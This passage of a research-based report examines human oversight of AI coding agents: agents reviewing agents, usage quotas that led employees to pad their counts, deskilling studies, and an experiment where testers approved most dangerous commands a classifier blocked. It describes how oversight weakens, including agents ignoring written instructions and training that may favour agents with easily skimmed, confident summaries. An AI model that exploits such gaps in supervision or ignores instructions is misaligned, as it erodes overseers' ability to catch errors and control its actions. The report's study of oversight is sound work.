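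The researchers then examined 102 discussions from three programming forums on Reddit, posted between May and August 2026. In the first 30 discussions, they tagged 366 passages about reviewing finished work and only 73 about monitoring an agent as it ran. Developers delegated reviewing to agents more than any other part of supervision. Typically, one agent writes the code, another criticises it, and the two repeat this until the reviewer finds no more problems. Some developers chose a reviewing agent from a different company, hoping it would have different blind spots. Others ran separate reviews for security, gaps in the tests and unnecessary complexity, because a single review of everything tended to produce generic advice.

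Developers also automated some checks with hooks, small programs that run whenever a certain event occurs. For example, a hook can run the relevant test after every edit, so the agent finds out immediately if it broke something. This is more dependable than a written instruction to run the test, which an agent may ignore during a long session.

Some of these practices keep a person involved in supervision. One developer built a relay that passes messages between two agents and, if anything odd happens, freezes and alerts him. Others still reviewed the code themselves after agents had reviewed it several times, because they thought people and agents catch different kinds of errors. They also made small corrections by hand when explaining them to an agent would have taken longer, and one periodically rewrote a risky function without help to keep his understanding of the program fresh.

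Park and colleagues didn't measure whether any of these arrangements catch more errors. They also chose the discussions with the most passages about supervision, so the people in them probably think about it more than most users do. Using several agents could work better than having a tired person skim a long list of changes, especially for catching routine mistakes. But a person still has to decide in advance what the reviewing agent should look for and when it should stop, and whoever reads the code at the end sees only what the agents have let through. If the developer at the online shop forgot to tell the agents about the Scottish islands, both could approve the new delivery charges, and she would have to notice the omission herself when she read the code.

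## What happens to oversight when employees are required to use AI?

Most of the developers who get agents to review other agents' work chose to use agents. People who are required to use them might supervise them quite differently. In the emissions experiment, sceptics caught more of the AI's errors than enthusiasts did, so some sceptics who are made to use agents might supervise them carefully. Others might do just enough to satisfy the rule and never look at the output.

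No published study appears to compare employees who must use AI with those who choose to on the share of errors they catch. Detailed records from two Chinese companies provide better evidence on what people do when an employer makes them use AI, although neither company's staff were supervising agents.

### A quota of 200 queries a month

One of the two is a medical-device company with about 9,000 employees. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, call it MedTech Corp to protect its identity. On 1 March 2025, MedTech opened an internal AI chatbot to everyone outside production. The chatbot drew on the company's technical documents, customer records and regulatory files, and a salesperson could use it to prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60. By the end of the month, only 14.8% of employees had asked it anything.

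On 31 March, the chief executive's office told all of these employees, about 5,000 people, to submit at least 200 queries a month. An employee who fell below 180 for the first time would get a formal warning, according to an earlier account of the same company, *The Double-Edged Sword of Mandatory AI Adoption* (Gong, Li and Pu, 2026). Employees who repeatedly fell short would be fined 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

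The order got many people to try the assistant. By the end of April, 46% had used it at least once, and by the end of June 59.1% had. About four in ten had still never used it, despite risking a fine for three months.

Employees who did use the AI mostly aimed for the quota. Of the monthly totals above zero, 12% were exactly 200 and 95% were no higher than 220. Each working day accounted for about 3% of queries early in the month and 7% to 8% in the last few days before the deadline. Of all queries, 31% were repeated or unrelated to work.

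The 31% could be too low, because the researchers counted a query as repeated only if it exactly matched one the same person had sent that month. A query with one word changed counted as new. People sometimes repeat a question to get a better answer, but Gong and colleagues doubt that this explains much of the repetition, because employees repeated queries mostly near the deadline and did so less when the company lowered the target.

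The logs don't record whether anyone read the answers. An employee who sends the same question over and over on the last afternoon of the month is presumably not checking the replies for mistakes. This hardly matters with a chatbot, because an unread answer does no harm. But if the developer at the online shop starts an agent on a pointless task to reach a quota, the agent can edit files and run commands while she does something else.

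### Half the quota

In July, after branches complained that 200 queries took too much time, headquarters lowered the target to 100. It announced this in a memo rather than a formal notice, and some branches treated the memo as an order while others waited for confirmation. Of the 42 branches in the analysis, 19 adopted the new target in July and eight more by December, while 15 kept enforcing the old one until the end of the year.

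This confusion produced something close to an experiment. Gong and colleagues compared the change in employees' behaviour when their branch switched with the change over the same months in branches where the target was still 200. The comparison is fair if both groups of branches would have followed the same trend without the switch. Their trends had matched before it, and nothing the researchers measured about a branch predicted when it would switch.

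| Monthly outcome per employee | Effect of lowering the target from 200 to 100 |
|---|---|
| All queries | 28.7 fewer (30% of the average) |
| Repeated or off-task queries | 26.0 fewer |
| Non-repeated, work-related queries | 2.7 fewer (not statistically significant) |
| Sales, for sales staff only | 7% higher |

Repeated and off-task queries made up about 90% of the fall. The estimate for work-related queries is imprecise, ranging from about 12 fewer to 6 more, so the company may have lost some useful ones. But each employee sent 11.5 more queries that scored highest for relevance to work. The sales figure comes from more than 500 people in eight branches, and the true increase could plausibly be between about 1% and 14%. Gong and colleagues can't tell whether sales rose because people spent less time filling the quota, asked better questions or rushed less at the end of the month.

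Employees who had tried the assistant before it was required also sent fewer repeated and off-task queries once the target fell. The higher target had apparently led them to pad their numbers too. An employer that sets a quota therefore can't assume that employees who already chose to use AI will keep using it the same way.

Because every branch got the original quota at the same time, the study can't show whether MedTech would have done better without one. A target of zero might have avoided the padding, but most staff had ignored the assistant when it was optional.

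### Three weeks without a choice

Requiring employees to use AI worked better at an online education company studied in *How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption* by Cao, Hu and colleagues. When the company's sales staff booked a trial lesson for a child who might sign up for a course, they could pick a teacher from a list or let an algorithm choose one. They used the algorithm for only about 20% of the children, according to CUHK Business School's *Can force adoption solve AI resistance?*, and tended to use it for those least likely to sign up.

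From 30 May to 19 June 2019, the company divided 171 sales workers into three groups. It made 59 of them use the algorithm for every booking and 53 choose every teacher by hand, while the other 59 could do either. The algorithm was about as good as the staff. Bookings in the compulsory group led to a purchase more often than those in the free-choice group, but the difference was about half a percentage point at most and wasn't statistically significant.

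The compulsory period raised use of the algorithm by 15.8 percentage points over the following month, when everyone could again choose whether to use it. Workers who had been required to use it also used it more for the promising customers they had previously kept for themselves.

According to Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI*, the researchers think the sales staff had been stuck in a cycle. They tried the algorithm mainly on customers who were unlikely to buy, so it seemed to perform badly, and they trusted it even less. Having to use it for every customer gave them a fairer sample. The workers whose success rate had risen most during the three weeks used the algorithm most afterwards, so habit alone doesn't explain the later increase in use. In the free-choice group, workers' use of the algorithm didn't change with their results.

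The workers were learning from noisy evidence, though. Those in the compulsory group made only about 70 bookings each during the experiment. Success rates rose by 1.6 percentage points on average in both the compulsory and free-choice groups, and the changes varied about as much from person to person in each. A worker whose sales went up may have had a lucky three weeks and credited the algorithm.

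The sales staff's original doubts would have made them poor supervisors, because they distrusted a tool that did the job as well as they did. But the experiment didn't teach anyone to catch the tool's mistakes. Workers in the compulsory group never saw the list of teachers and could only click a button to accept the algorithm's choice, so they couldn't notice or change a bad match. They also got clearer feedback than most supervisors of agents, because the company recorded whether a booking led to a purchase within 17 days.

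Requiring workers to use AI didn't noticeably make them more likely to leave the company. Thirty of the 171 workers left during the experiment, including 19% of the compulsory group and 20% of the free-choice group. But the experiment lasted only three weeks, and Cao warns that making people use AI without explaining why may increase their resistance.

With some changes, the same design could compare mandated users with volunteers. The company would ask everyone beforehand whether they wanted the algorithm, then make all of them use it but let them overrule the choices it showed them. The company could plant some bad matches and count how many each person stopped. It would also have to count the good matches each person rejected, because reluctant workers might stop more bad matches only by overruling more matches overall.

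### Doubts that don't improve the work

A reluctant user may doubt an AI without being able to do anything about it. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), participants said how comfortable they were with delegating to AI before they used it for a task. Those who were less comfortable were less confident in the result, but comfort was not measurably related to how valid or complete their work was. One of the least comfortable, a designer who was new to this kind of task, felt uneasy about relying on the AI's judgment but lacked the knowledge to replace it. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect on quality, and it didn't compare people who volunteered to use AI with people whose employers required it.

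Reluctance may also have little to do with the AI's output. HCAMag's *Why employees fake AI adoption, and how you can win them over* describes an argument by two Harvard Business School professors, Das Narayandas and Shunyuan Zhang, that many employees who nod along in meetings about AI and then avoid it are protecting their sense of being good at their jobs. If so, a reluctant supervisor could object to an agent's correct work about as readily as to its mistakes. The argument draws on the professors' research into resistance and doesn't measure how many mistakes anyone catches.

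### When a manager can see who relies on AI

An employer that sets a usage target has to track use, and people behave differently when somebody can see how much they rely on AI. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 American freelancers to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and clock. They chose a category for each image, then saw the recommendation of an AI they knew was right 85% of the time. If it disagreed with them, they could keep their own answer or switch. An HR specialist would then score them, and a good score improved their chances of a second job at double the pay. The specialist would see every freelancer's accuracy and, for two-thirds of them, how often they had switched.

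Freelancers whose switches were visible adopted the AI's answer for 26.2% of images, compared with 30.5% for the others, a reduction of 14%. Their accuracy was also lower, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%. In terms of signal detection theory, visibility made them stricter about switching but no better at spotting the AI's errors. When Almog took the data from freelancers with private switches and cancelled 14% of those switches at random, the AI's help improved their accuracy by almost exactly as much as it did for the visible group.

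The freelancers knew the specialist had instructions to judge them only on how accurate they would be at the same task, but they seem to have feared that switching would make them look unsure of their judgment. Their fear had some basis. When Almog asked returning freelancers to score one another, they deducted slightly more for three extra switches than for one wrong answer.

Almog's model shows how such a penalty should affect someone who wants the best possible score. Let κ be the probability that the AI is right, and *p* the freelancer's confidence in her own answer when the two disagree. If only accuracy counts, she should switch whenever *p* is below κ. If each switch also costs her λ, measured in correct answers, she should switch only when:

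***p* < κ − λ**

The returning freelancers' scores imply a penalty λ of about 0.36. If the AI is right 85% of the time, someone who expects that penalty should keep her own answer whenever she is more than 49% sure of it, even though the AI's answer would often be more likely to be right.

A reward for adopting the AI's answers makes λ negative, which raises the threshold. If each switch were worth a tenth of a correct answer to her, she should take the AI's answer even when she was 94% sure of her own. Almog tested only cases where people expected a penalty, so this prediction is untested.

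### Managers who distrust AI users

Managers seem to trust employees less when they know AI was involved. Dolan (2026), in *Six studies reveal the trust penalty of using AI on the job*, describes research by Samuel Meyers of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and his colleagues. In one experiment, 392 managers learned whether a worker had written a social media post unaided, generated it with an AI or copied it from somebody else. Without seeing the post, they had to decide whether to accept the worker's report of how long it took or pay to verify it. The predicted probability of accepting the report was 68% if the worker had written the post, 24% if an AI had, and 11% if the worker had copied it.

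The drop from 68% to 24% may make the loss of trust look larger than it was. A manager earned $1.50 for accepting an honest report, nothing for accepting an exaggerated one and $1.00 for verifying. Accepting therefore paid more on average only if the report had more than a two-in-three chance of being honest. If most managers thought the chance was close to that, a slight loss of trust would have changed many decisions. Trust did fall on ordinary survey questions too. But the managers were judging a claim about working time, so the experiment doesn't show that they would check AI-assisted work more carefully.

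The penalty persisted even among managers who used AI themselves. בליזובסקי (2026) reports in *מחקר* that it also persisted where the employer merely permitted AI, and lost statistical significance only where the employer explicitly encouraged it. Tangermann (2026) writes in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* that the penalty applies even in workplaces that encourage AI, which conflicts with the other two accounts.

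People who use AI can be paid less as well as trusted less. *The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 studies with 4,956 participants, in which people paid workers less if the workers had used AI, including gig workers who received real money. Being honest about using AI doesn't help either, according to another 13 experiments described in the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*.

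Meyers and his colleagues worry that employees may respond by hiding their use of AI. This would make errors harder to catch, because reviewers often look more closely at work they know an AI helped with. The coding platform OpenHands marks each line that an AI wrote for this reason, according to The Next Web's *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI*. If the developer at the online shop passes off an agent's pricing code as her own, the colleague who reviews it won't know to check it more closely. Reviews might therefore be better at an employer that openly encourages AI than at one that only tolerates it, because employees would be more willing to admit using it.

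Some managers may push employees to accept too much of an agent's work. *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) describes a survey of 5,002 workers who use AI, in which a third of managers and executives trusted AI over their own judgment, compared with 16.3% of employees. An employee who discards an agent's work may have to justify the decision to a manager who would have kept it.

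### How a usage target could discourage checking

Nobody appears to have measured whether usage targets make supervisors check less. They plausibly could, because checking takes time and doesn't count toward the target.

Suppose the developer at the online shop has 20 hours a week for work with agents. Giving an agent a task takes her 10 minutes, checking the result properly takes 20, and skimming it takes 5. She can handle 40 tasks a week and check them all properly. If her employer demands 60, she can check only 20 properly and has to skim the other 40. If a proper check catches 60% of errors and a skim catches 20%, the share of errors she catches falls from 60% to 33%. If one task in ten has an error, she would miss four errors a week instead of 1.6.

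She could also make trivial requests, as many people did at MedTech. If she made 21 that took a minute each, such as asking the agent what a file does, she would still have time to check 39 real tasks properly. On these assumptions, the shop's customers are better off if she games the target than if she meets it honestly. But the company's records would become less useful, because if it weighted its employees' catch rates by the number of sessions they supervised, it would give too much weight to sessions in which there was nothing to catch.

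A monthly deadline could weaken oversight further. MedTech's staff sent more than twice as many queries on each of the last working days of the month as on a day near the start. Someone who supervised agents on the same schedule would have the most output to check when she was most hurried, and approval fatigue might set in sooner.

The effect of a target also depends on what the employer counts. If it counts sessions, rejecting an agent's work doesn't lower the developer's score and may raise it, because a second attempt can count as another session. If it counts how much of her code the agent wrote, or how many of its suggestions she accepted, every rejection lowers her score. Almog's model predicts that people in this position will sometimes accept answers they believe are wrong. If she replaced the agent's faulty delivery charges with correct ones she wrote by hand, her employer would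 see only that she had used less AI that week.

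## Does using AI erode the skill that supervision needs?

A supervisor who skims an agent's work to meet a usage target could go back to checking it properly if her employer dropped the target, but that would be harder if she had forgotten how to judge the work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this loss of skill among operators of automated industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983).

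Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to an operator, who usually has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill to steady the process and cognitive skill to diagnose the fault. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new target level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and oscillates around it. Bainbridge argued that skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may control it like a beginner. The operator also has to take over when something is already wrong, which is likely to demand more skill than usual.

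The developer at the online shop could end up in the same position. If the agent makes all the routine changes to the delivery charges, she may get involved only when it has broken them on the busiest day of the year. By then she may have lost the programming skill she needs to fix them. If she started her career with an agent, she may never have learned it. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* treats this as the more awkward problem for employers. Or she may program as well as ever but no longer know this program, because the agent has rewritten most of it. An afternoon of reading might fix that, but learning to program would take her longer.

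### Doctors who already had the skill

The best-known evidence that people lose skills they once had comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI program can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their experience averaged nearly 28 years. The clinics introduced AI in late 2021 and switched it on or off depending on the date. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4%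 of the 795 examinations before and 22.4% of the 648 after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that the doctors may have been tired or short of time. He also questions whether such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and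 thinks they may just have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues similarly assume that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off. If so, the doctors may have kept the skill but not been using it.

Another of the study's results is hard to interpret. With AI's help, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, no better than the 28.4% before AI was introduced, although randomised trials generally find that AI raises the detection rate. The doctors may have become worse at spotting adenomas, with AI only partly making up for it, or the new patients may have had fewer of them. The biggest fall was at the clinic that started with the highest rate, 39.7%. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, since an unusually good three months is likely to be followed by more ordinary ones.

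A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
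|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. Afterwards, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors were about as good as they had been at the start, though one of them did only 14 examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is still consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

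Both studies could be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after the AI had gone, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The AI's effect on skill may therefore wear off once people stop using it. If so, the Polish result is more relevant to agents, since a developer who likes her agent is unlikely to give it up for months. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, but doctors may improve enough with experience over three years to hide a loss of skill. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from September 2026, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent, which seems fair.

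### Developers learning something new

The evidence that AI can stop people acquiring a skill is stronger, because it comes from a randomised trial. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python every week but didn't know Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with it. Half had an AI assistant that would write the answer if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, which they had known about in advance.

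The AI group scored 50% on average, and the group without AI scored 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. According to Anthropic, whose researchers ran the trial, the score gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding what is wrong with code. The group without AI had made more mistakes during the task, and the researchers think fixing those mistakes helped that group learn to debug.

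The quiz focused on debugging, reading code and understanding concepts because the researchers considered these the most important skills for overseeing AI-written code. This focus makes the trial more relevant to supervision than most studies of learning.

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How participants used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
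|---|---|---|---|
| Asked it to write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Relied on it to debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked it for code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |

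The 12 people in the bottom three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the people without AI, while the 12 in the top three averaged about 33%. The two who scored 86% worked almost exactly like the four who asked the AI to write everything, but they then made sure they understood the result. People who relied on the AI to debug or check their code scored lowest. A supervisor does the same thing when she asks an agent whether its own work is correct.

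These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working. The most curious programmers may have asked the most questions and would perhaps have done well anyway. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it doesn't show whether the gap would last. A developer who needed Trio every day might soon catch up. In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke complains that people have taken the paper as proof that AI makes its users "slower and dumber". The AI group wasn't slower, and half of the AI users learned about as much as the people who worked without AI.

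AI can also help people learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reviewed the records of six doctors and found that those trained with AI later did better colonoscopies on their own than those trained conventionally. Six doctors are too few to settle anything, but the result may differ from the programming trial's because a program that marks a polyp shows the trainee what to look for, while one that writes the code can keep the learner from ever seeing the problem.

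*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that, in repeated experiments, people perform better with AI but afterwards show equal or lower ability without it. It doesn't conclude that AI is eroding learning on a large scale, because nobody has measured that. Companies' usage data cover enormous numbers of people but don't record what any of them learned.

### Losing track of one's own code

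A skilled programmer can still fail to understand a program that an agent wrote for her. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a web version of noughts and crosses with a larger board and slightly different rules. Half used an agent that edited their code directly. The others used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

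The agent users finished sooner and met more of the requirements than the chatbot users. Everyone then took a surprise 12-question quiz on their own code. The agent users scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower. With a gap that size, the average chatbot user would outscore roughly four in five agent users.

Finally, the students had 20 minutes to add coloured symbols, a reset button and a new way to win. They could all use the limited chatbot for this, but not the agent. Most of the agent users' early advantage disappeared. They started with better code but understood it less well. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had built theirs with the chatbot did better at extending them.

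Using the agent also hid differences in skill. Students who knew more about web programming wrote better first versions with the chatbot, but nearly everyone who used the agent had a good first version. The less skilled agent users still understood theirs less. A manager who saw only the finished websites couldn't have told which students were ready to supervise the next change.

At least once, six students typed their next request without explicitly accepting or rejecting the agent's edits, so the edits were accepted automatically. These students averaged 62% on the questions, compared with 78% for the seven who at least once accepted changes file by file. But those seven already knew more at the start, and they still understood their code less well than the average chatbot user. One student admitted to rarely reviewing the code despite knowing this would be "detrimental in the long run".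 Agent users recognised that they understood less, but most still preferred the agent.

The participants were students working on a small game, and the AI model, GPT-4.1, was already old. They also had to answer questions about their code while seeing only a few snippets of it, whereas a supervisor can open the file. Agent users did clearly worse on three of the four types of question. The exception asked how the website would change if somebody altered a particular snippet, which is probably the question most like reviewing an agent's edit. So the study is good evidence that agent users remember less about their code, but weaker evidence that they would misjudge a change to it.

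### The paradox of supervision

Anthropic's own engineers worry about these effects. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that the company surveyed 132 of them and interviewed 53 in August 2025. The engineers said they used Claude in 60% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier. Second Brain's *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* summarises a finding from the survey that Anthropic calls a "paradox of supervision": overseeing AI effectively takes deep technical skill, and relying on AI too much may erode that skill.

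The survey recorded what engineers believed about their skills but didn't test those skills. Anthropic asked for respondents' names at the start of the questionnaire, titled *Claude at Work Survey*, and some may not have wanted to tell the company that Claude was making them worse at their jobs. Anthropic also asked them to estimate from memory how much they had used AI 12 months before, so the 28% figure may be unreliable.

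Mitchell and colleagues generalise this worry, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". A supervisor needs judgement, alertness and knowledge of the task, which she maintains by looking for evidence, considering alternatives and building her own understanding. Agents take over much of that activity, so the longer she works with them, the less able she becomes to oversee them.

They also describe how the problem could make itself worse. Developers often use people's approval to train AI models and to judge how well agents work. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour agents that write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Supervisors would then find errors even harder to notice, even if no developer intended this.

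Mitchell and her co-authors consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while people using an agent are expected to authorise actions as a plan unfolds. They add that agents are improving faster than anyone can study their effects. They also cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But nobody in that study had to catch an agent's errors, and the paper reports no experiment of its own.

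The slogan also seems too broad. It covers all overseeing, but in Shen and Tamkin's trial the people who scored low tended to hand work over and not try to understand the result. Someone who traces every change an agent makes gets a lot of practice at reading code, perhaps more than from writing it. The argument is more convincing for a supervisor who mostly waits and approves, as many apparently do. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that even experienced developers rarely watched their agents work.

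### Doing a task and catching errors in it

Most of these studies measure how well people do a task, not how well they catch an AI's mistakes. The Polish doctors looked for adenomas without AI, and nobody counted how often they noticed something the AI had missed. Balepur and colleagues' students answered questions about code and extended it, but didn't have to stop the agent from doing anything. Shen and Tamkin's debugging questions are the closest to supervision, but a debugging quiz gives people good reason to expect a bug, and a supervisor has to suspect one without that cue.

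It is reasonable to expect the two abilities to be connected. In Benk and Miller's word puzzles, people who knew more about the task were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, though their knowledge didn't stop the AI from making them more lenient. If the same is true of code, a developer who loses her skill would find it harder to tell good changes from bad ones, but she wouldn't necessarily approve more changes overall.

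Researchers would have to test this carefully, because a supervisor's catch rate can fall even if her skill doesn't. Suppose the shop's agent makes ten errors a month, six obvious and four subtle, and the developer catches 90% of the obvious ones and 30% of the subtle ones, or 6.6 of the ten overall. A new model then stops making the obvious errors. She now catches 1.2 of the remaining four, so her catch rate has dropped from 66% to 30% although her skill hasn't changed.

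The shop is better off, since she misses 2.8 errors a month instead of 3.4. If lack of practice cut her catch rate for subtle errors to 20%, she would miss 3.2, still slightly fewer than at the start. Some deskilling may therefore be tolerable if agents improve quickly enough. But the remaining errors are the ones she is worst at catching, much as Bainbridge would have expected. A safety case based on her earlier 66% catch rate would be badly wrong.

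A fair experiment would randomly assign developers to use agents heavily or lightly for several months. Both groups would review the same mixture of correct and faulty changes before and after, so that harder errors couldn't be mistaken for weaker skills. Counting the correct changes they rejected would show whether they had become less skilled or just more lenient. Nobody appears to have done this, and METR's difficulties suggest that some of the most enthusiastic users would refuse to take part.

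### New skills in place of old ones

Even if old skills fade, people may develop new ones that suit supervision better. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues call this "skill reallocation" in their 2025 letter about the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. A doctor who can rely on AI to spot polyps might spend less effort scanning each image and more on making sure the camera reaches every part of the bowel. They think this shift becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues say they designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to draw definitive conclusions. Their data don't show whether the doctors got better at anything else.

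*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes someone who learned to supervise agents without having the old skill. She had no formal training in software engineering, but used coding agents to build a system that a healthcare practice relied on for its notes, schedules and payroll. Reading all the code wasn't realistic, so over time she developed other controls. She approved each plan, had a separate agent review each change, and tried out new features on a private copy before releasing them. She also had tests checked by recreating the failure they were supposed to detect, because, she said, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." The researchers found that her checks covered 69 of 84 items from established security guidance, though that guidance hadn't been consulted in making them.

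Her controls worked best for things she could see, such as whether a page behaved as she wanted, and failed in less visible parts of the system. Several monitors checked that the steps in a backup had run, but not that they had produced a usable backup. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. Another monitor flagged legitimate long-running work as a fault and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the system. An experienced engineer might have anticipated some of these problems, although experienced engineers make such mistakes too. This is one person's project, and Ferris and Bonilla don't claim that her methods reduced the number of defects.

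Some professional developers also say they are doing new kinds of work. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers about what AI let them do that they couldn't do before. About 12% described new work, such as building for AI agents and directing them, while 45% described doing familiar work faster. Choudhuri argues that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so developers must keep supplying the judgement. In the better outcome the paper envisages, that judgement grows along with the AI's skill. But the survey relied on developers' own accounts and didn't test whether their judgement had improved.

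New skills probably add to the old ones more than they replace them. Someone without much technical knowledge can usefully ask whether a backup works, but working out why it doesn't may take a lot of it. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, people who knew more about their task also got better results.

### Are volunteers more exposed?

If people lose skills through lack of practice, volunteers should be at greater risk because they tend to hand more work to AI. Some developers turned down METR's paid experiment because they would have had to do half their work without AI. These developers are unlikely to get much practice working without it.

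But how people use AI may matter more than how much they use it. A volunteer who asks her agent to explain each unfamiliar change could learn more than a reluctant colleague who just accepts the code. In Microsoft's survey, people who built and ran agents were more likely than other AI users to say they did some work without AI to keep their skills sharp. Volunteers may also start with more skill, so they could lose some and still supervise better than their colleagues. However, Balepur and colleagues' students preferred the agent even though they recognised that they understood less, so people can't be relied on to stop using AI when they notice this effect.

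None of these studies compares volunteers with mandated users. The Polish clinics switched the AI on and off by date, so the doctors didn't decide when to use it. Allan Tucker of Brunel University of London told the Science Media Centre that the doctors were clearly experienced and interested in taking part, and that less experienced or less tech-savvy professionals might behave differently. Shen and Tamkin assigned people to tools at random, as did Balepur and colleagues. That was the right way to measure the tools' effects, but it doesn't show what happens to people who choose to use them.

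Any loss of skill among heavy users would matter more to an employer, because they supervise more of the work. In the invented company of 100 employees, the 20 enthusiasts supervise most of the sessions. If their catch rate fell by five percentage points, the company's average per session would fall from about 16% to 12%. The same fall among the other 80 employees would lower it only to about 14%.

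Mandates may be a greater danger to beginners. Anthropic warns that junior developers under time pressure may use AI to finish as fast as possible and never learn to debug. A junior developer whose employer counts her agent sessions has a reason to work like the four people who asked the AI to write everything, since they finished fastest. A senior colleague who resents the same rule had already learned to program before it existed. A programmer who has to approve someone else's pull request may never have understood that part of the program, so she can be unprepared to judge the agent's work even if she has never used an agent herself.

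## How often do reviewers stop a dangerous action, and does an automatic check do better?

A skilled supervisor can still approve a dangerous command without reading it. In an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, while the company's automatic action check blocked most of them. Anthropic published the results in August 2026 as part of its case for making the check the default in Claude Code.

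### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired the testers through a research company and gave them coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, a prompt to approve the dangerous command replaced an ordinary permission prompt, though nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier behind the automatic check blocked 89%.

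Anthropic sells Claude Code, and the check lets customers leave its agents running for longer, so the company has an interest in this result. Its announcement doesn't list the commands or give the number of harmless ones the testers refused. If the commands were the kinds the classifier is designed to block, the test favoured the classifier. The testers also weren't working on their own code. Someone who approves the deletion of practice files has less to lose than the developer at the online shop, who would have to explain the missing orders to her employer. But the testers may have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated. These biases would have to be very large to reverse the result. Even if people caught four times as many dangerous commands in their own projects, they would catch only 54%.

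The announcement also doesn't compare testers who liked agents or used them often with the other testers. The study therefore shows that people in general miss many dangerous actions, but not which kind of supervisor misses more.

### What a person adds to the check

A cautious company might want to keep both the person and the classifier. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands testers approved, and that testers refused 6 commands the classifier allowed. The rest of this table follows from those two numbers and the totals.

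| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the classifier stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. If the testers' misses had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have refused about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands it allowed, but they refused only 6. A shortfall that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a hundred such studies, so some of the commands were probably hard for both to recognize as dangerous.

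A safety case that assumed the two miss rates were independent would multiply them and predict that 9.5% of dangerous commands get past both. The actual figure was 10.4%. The difference is small here only because the testers caught so few of the commands. With a more careful reviewer, assuming independence could produce a much larger error.

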